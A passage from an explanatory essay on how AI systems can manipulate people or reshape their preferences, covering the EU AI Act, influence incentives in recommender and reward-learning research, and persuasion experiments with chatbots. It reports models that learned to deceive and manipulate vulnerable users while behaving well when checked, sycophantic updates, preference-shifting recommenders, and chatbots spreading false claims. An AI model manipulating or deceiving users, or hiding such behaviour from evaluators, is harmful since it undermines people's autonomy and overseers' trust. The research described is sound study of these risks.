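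We need Christman's proviso to rule out a Beth who approves of her own brainwashing. To apply it, we need to know when an influence has damaged someone's ability to reflect, which is close to the question that the accounts of manipulation were meant to answer. The reasoning is still circular, but less tightly than before, because people who disagree about the value of hard work could still agree on whether Beth can consider an objection to her new life or describe what she has given up.

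It also helps to gather evidence that is less likely to reflect the influence itself. The phone could stop playing the tone for six months before anyone asks the commuter what she thinks. Researchers could interview people who left a religious community as well as those who stayed. Neither method is conclusive, because some influences last and people who leave have their own reasons to be critical.

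The opposite danger is that we suspect manipulation whenever people approve of lives we dislike, so that nobody's word counts against our own opinion. Sarah Skwire makes this complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who described various sales practices as manipulative. She accuses them of inferring manipulation because people poorer than themselves had bought things the two economists wouldn't have bought. Whatever the merits of her example, a choice that looks foolish to someone else is weak evidence that anybody interfered with it.

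### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

AI developers have to decide what their systems may say before philosophers agree. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), many of them at Google DeepMind, offer definitions for this purpose in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine how they make decisions. Both definitions cover changes to beliefs, preferences and behaviour, so whether an output is manipulative doesn't depend on which of these it changes.

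El-Sayed and colleagues then distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what the person ends up thinking or doing, from process harm, which comes from how the influence works. They think manipulation always involves some process harm because it damages the person's autonomy. The remark about Monday would do the commuter process harm even if the city sped up the bus the next day and she benefited. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. A system might use good arguments to convince someone to eat more healthily, and he might go on to develop an eating disorder.

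Developers can look for process harm without predicting what will happen to each user, which is a large practical advantage. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight, but trying to make either of them doubt their own memory is objectionable.

The line between informing and manipulating is still hard to draw for true statements. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways an AI system can persuade, in a category they rate as an intermediate risk. But a cherry-picked fact may be relevant, and so fit their definition of rational persuasion. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and that a single conversation often contains both.

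They rate personalisation as the lowest risk. Their example is a system that recommends the train by mentioning its speed to someone in a hurry and its low emissions to someone who worries about carbon. That is fair if both people already have settled priorities. But if the commuter's *w* could be anything from 2 to 5 until she thinks about it, a system that picks the argument most likely to get her on the train also helps decide what she cares about.

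In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count how often a model uses manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm, and measure how far people's beliefs and behaviour change, as a proxy for outcome harm. The second measure doesn't separate manipulation from fair persuasion, so they call it "persuasive efficacy". The comparison group read cards with information chosen to favour one side, and didn't talk to a model. The difference between the groups therefore shows what conversation added to one-sided information, not the effect of the one-sidedness itself.

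### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some AI systems outright in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
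- As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

If an AI assistant made the remark about Monday, it might well meet the first three conditions, but 53 minutes a week is probably not significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions in particular important effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests. So the law allows a lot of influence that El-Sayed and colleagues would call manipulative. This is reasonable for a law that bans products, because regulators would otherwise have to investigate every misleading sentence. Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons why developers should use a broader definition. Developers can observe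 a model's outputs before its release, but not the harm it later causes. Small harms to individuals may also add up to a large one. A million commuters who each lost 53 minutes a week would together lose more than 880,000 hours a week.

The Act requires only an effect, and its preamble states that a provider need not have intended the harm, so it also avoids the puzzle of whether manipulation requires intention. A program might try out thousands of messages and keep the ones that sell most, without anyone choosing a manipulative one. Some philosophers deny that a system with no intentions can manipulate, and others say that it does so only in a looser sense. Klenk's account fits such a program well, because the program selects messages for their results, without regard to anyone's reasons.

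The preamble says that the bans shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, that meets medical standards, for example on explicit consent, and that ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 add that the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy.

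The ban's wording fits beliefs better than goals. The hidden tone is clearly a subliminal technique, but after it has changed the commuter's goals, she knows how long the bus takes and how much carbon her car emits. She can make a well-informed decision by the standards of a *w* that she never chose. A court could say that the tone impaired her ability to decide while it was changing her goals. But unless the court read "informed decision" to mean more than having the facts, the ban might not cover the clearest case of unfairly changing someone's goals.

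## Why an AI system might be rewarded for shaping preferences

A company can unintentionally build an AI system that changes what its users want. Scoring the system on user satisfaction may be enough to cause this, because the system can raise its score by changing what satisfies users.

Suppose the commuter uses a travel app that suggests a trip each morning, and she rates the trip afterwards. Her rating is the negative of the trip's cost as she sees it. With *w* at 2, a drive gets −38. The designers train the app to get the highest ratings it can, and it has two ways to improve on −38:

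- It can show her that the bus takes 33 minutes and not 50. She takes the bus and rates it −35, a gain of 3 points.
- It can show her funny videos mocking people who worry about carbon, until she stops caring about it. Her *w* falls to 0, she drives the same car along the same road, and she rates the trip −30, a gain of 8 points.

If training tries showing her many things and reinforces whatever is followed by high ratings, it will reinforce showing her the videos, even if the app has no plan for her and no representation of her goals. AI researchers would say the app has an influence incentive, meaning that changing the user's evaluations is part of its best-scoring behaviour. It would have no reason to show her the film about floods, because a *w* of 8 makes every trip that emits carbon look worse to her.

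In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software that picks content to maximise clicks does better if it makes its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "hidden" as long as the system does not act on it, and they warn that a change in the training method can reveal it.

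### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Russell and colleagues model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is usually modelled with a fixed reward function that scores each of the system's actions. In their model, those actions can change the person's reward function. Two versions of the same person may then score the same action differently, and the model does not specify whose score should count.

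In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it later stops, he returns to normal. The original Bob scores a step with conspiracy content at −100, and the conspiracy theorist scores it at 100. An appendix describes another example as mathematically identical. In that example, the original person scores doing nothing at 10, and the changed person scores it at −100.

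Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time.

| Steps | Total if it does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Changing Bob earns the system more reward from the third step onward. His original self would score three steps of conspiracies at −300, and his changed self would give the same score to three steps without any, so no course of action is best by the standards of both selves.

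Carroll, Foote and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible versions and can't go back from the second to the first. If the changed person would give even a slightly higher long-run average score than the system could ever get from the original, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing him.

A system that maximises the sum of scores given at different times can even end up doing something that every version of the person opposes. In another of their examples, someone scores the system's inaction at 5 and its interference at 0. Interference changes her scores to 25 for inaction and 20 for interference. Both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system does best by interfering because the changed person scores both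 options higher.

### Looking less far ahead

If the system considered only the next step, it would leave the original Bob alone. One remedy is therefore to train systems to be short-sighted, but this encourages other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but erodes readers' trust in the site later, so clickbait does best under a short horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may make it worthwhile to build addictive habits, which take time to form.

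It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a video site trains a recommender to predict how long a viewer will stay if it shows her a given video, and then always shows the video with the longest predicted stay. The recommender doesn't plan ahead, but how long she stays also depends on what it shows her next, and the site keeps retraining it on data from its latest version. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that each round of retraining works like a step of reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender eventually behaves as if it had planned the whole session. Such retraining could reveal one of Krueger's hidden incentives without anyone at the site deciding to use a longer horizon.

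Later work has looked for a compromise. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to consider one step at a time, but has an overseer score each step by how useful she expects it to be later. The system gets no extra reward for a multi-step plan that she wouldn't approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on systems that cheat at tasks, not on systems that change their users. The system could also still influence the overseer's evaluations.

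### Training on a thumbs-up

Language models usually learn from people who read responses and then compare them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that by the time people judge a response, it has already affected them. A response that wins them over by flattering them or hiding information can get as much credit as a good one. In most of this training the judges are paid annotators, so the model has an incentive to influence annotators, and this affects users only if the same tricks work on them.

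A system trained on feedback from its users can be rewarded for manipulating them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble ordinary use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked 50 conversations at random would see one bad one on average, and often none. Further safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad responses, helped in some settings and backfired in others.

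The users were simulated, and some were designed to be vulnerable, so the experiment can't show how many real people such a model could exploit. It is good evidence that a model will learn in training to exploit a weakness if there is one. It is weaker evidence that the model will learn to change what users want, since a model that gets a thumbs-up by lying may have changed only what the user believes.

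In a milder case outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in spring 2025 because the update had made the model excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

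### Whose evaluation counts

If adding up people's scores as they give them has these effects, designers could instead use other scores, such as those the person would have given at the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind. The table applies them to Bob over three steps, assuming he starts as his original self.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Does the system show Bob conspiracies? | Main weakness |
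| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | Yes (100 against 30) | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Yes (300 against 30) | Rewards any influence that has won him over by the end |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | No | Can prevent him from changing his mind |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as he would have become without the system | No | Can't help him improve on that |
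| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the system mustn't alter how his evaluations develop | No | Forbids most useful actions |
| Myopic | Bob's now, for the next step only | No | Allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of Bob, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version Bob could become, each with a veto | No | Often permits only inaction |

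The final objective gives the system the most freedom. Changing Bob is optimal under this objective even if there is only one step, because Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist when he scores that step.

A system rewarded according to a person's initial evaluations has a reason to preserve them, since it gains nothing if he later changes his mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial views would encourage any unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed when he arrived. Learning his views again every month might not help, because the chatbot would have had a month to reinforce them.

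Scoring a system by a person's initial evaluations can also reward it for changing that person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He would never start without encouragement. If his ambition is the standard, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will hate the life once he has it. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because he would keep the ambition if nobody pushed him.

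The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid this by leaving him alone. ParetoUD, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose themselves, permits a course of action only if every version of the person likes the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. Among the permitted options, it picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

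Most choices are less convenient. The example that supplied Bob's missing scores is about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but once it has got her to exercise, she wants it to nudge her every time. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Any rule that works only from the scores must therefore treat them alike, so it either turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or leaves Diana on the couch. (Not everyone will think that nudging Diana is right. She did ask to be left alone.)

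### A recommender with a penalty

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to discourage a recommender from changing its users' preferences. They simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near two of those points, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences toward those points.

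The penalty scores each item three times. The first score is the engagement it gets from the user as she is now. The second is what it would have got from her as she was at the start, and the third is what it would have got if random recommendations had shaped her tastes instead. Carroll and colleagues use the random recommendations to approximate how tastes would develop without a recommender. An item gets a high total only if all three versions of the user would have liked it.

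| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement and drove users' preferences towards a single point. Users ended up clicking on things they wouldn't have wanted before. The penalty kept their preferences much closer to where they had started. It also reduced engagement by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would notice it.

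The improvement in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum. A second result is more informative. Real companies can't see their users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. A penalised far-sighted recommender trained using this model still scored 15.52 when tested on the simulated users' actual preferences.

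The model needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and in this test Carroll and colleagues gave it the correct one. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would manipulate people, and that real users may change in more complicated ways.

### Counting only some of the effects

Farquhar and colleagues take a different approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They give the system no credit for what it gains through changes in the user, but they don't penalise the changes themselves.

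The travel app can affect the commuter's rating along two causal paths, by changing which trip she takes and by changing how much she cares about carbon. Under a path-specific objective, the designers choose a default action, such as showing her nothing, work out what her *w* would have been in that case, and use that value to score everything the app does. The mocking videos raise her actual rating from −38 to −30, but with *w* held at 2 the drive still scores −38, so the app gains nothing by showing them. If the app finds a road that cuts the drive to 27 minutes, the score rises to −35 and the app gets full credit for the improvement.

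This removes what researchers call an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by asking whether it would matter if the system could choose its influence on one thing separately from its influence on everything else. Being able to set her *w* would be very useful to an app that simply maximises ratings, but useless to the path-specific app.

The app may still change her by accident. It might show her the same videos because they keep her entertained on a slow drive, and her *w* would fall just as far. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on a condition they call stability, which roughly means that the thing they want to protect is safe as long as the system has no incentive to steer it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that the recommender in Farquhar's own simulations doesn't seem to meet this condition, so they use a broader definition of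 an influence incentive that covers side effects too. On their definition, an objective has an influence incentive if every best way of pursuing it makes the person's evaluations develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

### When telling the truth counts as a shift

So far, the app's designers have been able to see *w*. In practice, they would learn a reward function from the commuter's choices and ratings. Suppose it consists of one score for the car and one for the bus. At first the car gets −38 and the bus gets −52, because she thinks the bus takes 50 minutes. Once she sees the real timetable, the learned score for the bus rises by 17 points to −35, although her *w* is still 2.

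If the designers penalise changes in the learned scores, they also penalise telling her the truth. The three-part score from the 2022 simulation can be applied to her case. If the app shows her the timetable and she takes the bus, that trip gets −35 from her current self, −52 from her initial self, and −52 from the self who would have seen random messages and never found out, for a total of −139. If the app keeps quiet and she drives, all three give −38, and the total is higher, at −114, so the app learns to leave her misinformed.

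Most of the eight objectives would also keep the app from showing her the timetable. Her initial and natural evaluations both favour the car. The constrained objective forbids any change in her evaluations, including one that comes from seeing the timetable. ParetoUD rules out the bus because her misinformed self thinks it is 14 points worse. The real-time and final objectives would have the app show her the timetable, but they are the same two objectives that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

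In their appendices, Carroll, Foote and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method outputs when used to learn how she would currently evaluate things. Existing methods pick up much more than preferences. Their output may imply that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who has just eaten breakfast dislikes breakfast. The paper therefore uses "cognitive state" for everything that affects a person's evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions.

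They agree that it would be strange to say someone's reward function had changed when only her beliefs about the world had. But a learning method can leave such changes out only if it separates beliefs from preferences, which they expect to be very hard, partly for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Even with such a method, the designers would have to decide how the person's beliefs should affect the scoring of actions. One option they mention is to score every action as she would if her beliefs were correct, so that the system gains nothing by deceiving her.

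A simpler solution for the bus is for the designers to describe trips by minutes taken and kilograms emitted instead of as "car" or "bus". The app can then learn that the commuter gives −35 to any trip that takes 33 minutes and emits 1 kg. Seeing the timetable doesn't change that value, so her learned reward function stays the same and a penalty on shifts leaves the app free to inform her. Adding freshness to the description of the sushi works the same way.

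It works less well for the film about floods. The designers would have to include the damage that a kilogram of carbon does, and find out how much damage she thought it did before and after the film. They couldn't learn that from her choices alone. The simulated users of 2022 already posed a similar problem, because their tastes shifted partly in response to what they expected the recommender to offer. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about much more than that, and say that capturing these effects might take far more data.

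Separating beliefs from preferences would also help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Bob's new appetite for conspiracy videos probably depends on his believing them. If the designers scored the videos as he would with correct beliefs, the changed Bob might reject them too, and the two versions of him would no longer disagree. Diana may have no false beliefs to correct. She can know that she'll be glad of the exercise and still be too tired to want it, so her case would remain difficult even if the model separated beliefs from preferences.

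### What designers could aim for instead

Limiting influence makes most sense for systems whose job doesn't involve changing anyone. A map can do its job without changing its users' values, but a tutor or therapist often can't. A news feed has to show people something, so its designers can't easily say what having no influence would mean.

ParetoUD allows only actions that every version of a person would welcome, which avoids having to compare one version's scores with another's. But it gives a veto to every version the system could bring about, including ones that would exist only if the system misled the person. For example, the system might be able to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist but never do so. If that version of him would object to an action, the rule forbids it, even if the action helps Bob and he would thank the system for it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that the rule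 is very cautious, and add that if it leaves a system with nothing useful to do, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

A third option is to aim at informed preferences. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should pursue what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. This handles the timetable better than the alternatives. The informed commuter gives the bus −35, so the app should show her the real time, and it can't raise that score by lying to her. But if she could know the facts and still have a *w* of either 2 or 0, someone has to decide which one the informed commuter has. The philosophical doubts about whether a fully informed person is still the same person apply here too, and the company that builds the app would decide what counts as being informed.

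Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, a travel app ought to give accurate times and shouldn't try to talk anyone out of caring about carbon, even if doing so would make its users happier. We can tell that the mocking videos break this standard and the timetable doesn't without measuring the commuter's *w*. The proposal resembles Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship.

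This seems the most practical of the four for systems with a narrow job. It's harder to apply to a chatbot that someone uses both as a tutor and for company, because different standards apply to those roles and people disagree about both. The designers would also have to change how they train the system. If they wrote a rule against the mocking videos but kept training the app only on the commuter's ratings, it would still gain 8 points from any video with the same effect that the rule didn't mention.

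## What experiments show about how AI systems change people's minds

The travel app in the last section was invented, and simulated users can't show how real people respond. Researchers have tested AI systems on many thousands of real people. Most of these studies measured attitudes by asking people how much they agreed with a statement before and after a conversation. Either route can change an attitude. If the commuter's support for spending more on buses rises from 40 to 50 out of 100, she may have learned how fast the bus is, or she may have come to care more about carbon. A few studies measured a factual belief or an action instead.

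### Chatbots that argue with facts

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position out of 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

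Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models told to use moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) or deep canvassing (asking about personal experience and listening without judging) moved opinion less than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point.

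Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Instructions that led the models to make more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across experimental conditions. This is good evidence that the models persuaded people mainly by supplying what looked like information. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or write more clearly.

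Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 per cent under the other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 claims, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to explain why the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of good ones and start making false ones.

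It's less certain how much more persuasive a conversation is than a single written message. The same models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Its studies were much smaller, so they could have missed a difference of this size.

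### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers randomly matched each of the American study's 2,306 participants with a chatbot arguing for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They told the chatbot to be polite and factual and to acknowledge the voter's views.

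Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots shifted ratings of the candidates by about ten points on average. According to one summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

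People mostly want a candidate to win because of what they expect that candidate to do, so a voter can change her rating of a candidate without changing what she wants from a government. The chatbots relied on policy and evidence, so they more likely changed what voters expected than what they wanted, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the truth. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can exploit such imbalances in what models know. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it's unclear how many voters would choose to have such a conversation.

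### Debaters, canvassers and a speed limit

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

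The human debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised their effect to 9.7 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still about four points larger.

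The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With them, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also felt that they had learned less, and this rating fell by nearly twice as much as their rating of how well their partner understood them.

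This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation because the researchers assigned the speed limit at random. But a limit on words cuts everything the model says, including anecdotes and compliments. It's also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, whatever is on it. They would then have formed a belief about the quality of the case while hardly using the facts.

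Participants were poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were like the judge who doesn't know the error rate of the prosecutor's test.

### What happened when chatbots argued about conspiracies

Studies of conspiracy theories measure a factual belief directly, so they are easier to interpret. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

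In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers tested whether the facts were responsible for the effect. When they told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence, the effect largely disappeared, so a friendly conversation with an attentive partner wasn't enough on its own.

The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. The model was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. This is what one would expect if the beliefs rested on those claims, and it is the clearest sign in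 these studies that a chatbot had misinformed people without changing what they cared about.

The studies also differ in how long their effects lasted.

| What the researchers measured | Immediate effect | What remained later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | About 20% lower | All of it after 2 months |
| Agreement with a policy (GPT-4o, 2025) | About 10 points | 36–42% after 1 month |
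| Agreement with a policy (AI, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Agreement with a policy (human persuaders, 2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which may be chance |
| Share of a £1 bonus given to charity (AI, 2026) | 21.3 points | Nothing detectable after 4.5 months |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the models, people and delays all differ. The pattern may arise because people who lose their main evidence for a conspiracy theory don't get it back, whereas they keep hearing arguments about tax or immigration from other sources. The fading counts against the idea that one conversation usually gives someone a lasting new goal. It doesn't show that values stayed the same, since a new concern can fade as easily as a new fact can be forgotten.

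### Acting without changing one's mind

An attitude score is a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to a model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. They counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

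The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways of changing attitudes but the worst of eight ways of getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the methods. Helping people plan when and how they would act and asking for a small commitment before a larger one were among the better single methods.

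Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't support the petition at first, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A supporter can sign without changing her beliefs about nuclear weapons or how much she cares about them. The chatbot may have reminded her of a goal she already had, made signing seem easier, or made it awkward to refuse. In Dietrich and List's terms, it may have made a property of the action motivate her for a few minutes. So a change in behaviour is no better proof of new goals than a change in attitude.

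The fundraising experiment in the study of expert persuaders had a similar result. After talking to a model, participants gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a comparison group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence. The model was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, which is information about the effects of an action. But donors also rated the model higher than the canvassers on every other method of persuasion the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and pressure to commit, so it's hard to say what made them give.

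### Telling a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative tactics help an AI system change people's minds, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In one condition, Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, and was told to use particular manipulative cues. In another, it had a covert goal but was instead told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The comparison group read the one-sided cards described earlier.

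In the policy studies, participants rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They could then agree to sign a petition and give up some of their pay to an organisation that shared their view. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. (The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.)

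The table gives the share of participants who did each thing, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on switching include only people who began on the other side.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to use manipulative cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
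| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of the model clearly beat the cards in every policy and finance row except donations. In health, only the model with manipulative instructions beat them, and only at getting people to switch. The weaker health results may partly reflect the comparison group, which read what looked like unusually convincing reviews from other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on supplements than on policy or finance.

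Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of the tested model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. Yet the two versions did about equally well in the policy studies.

The instructions did get more people to switch supplements, and they made more people favour their original fund even more strongly. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so they can't say whether the cues caused these effects.

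Results also varied by cue. Participants changed less in the intended direction in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where the model disparaged a group or raised doubts about the participant's sources of information. These correlations don't prove that appeals to fear backfire, because the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. The counts of cues are also uncertain, because the model used to detect them agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set of difficult examples.

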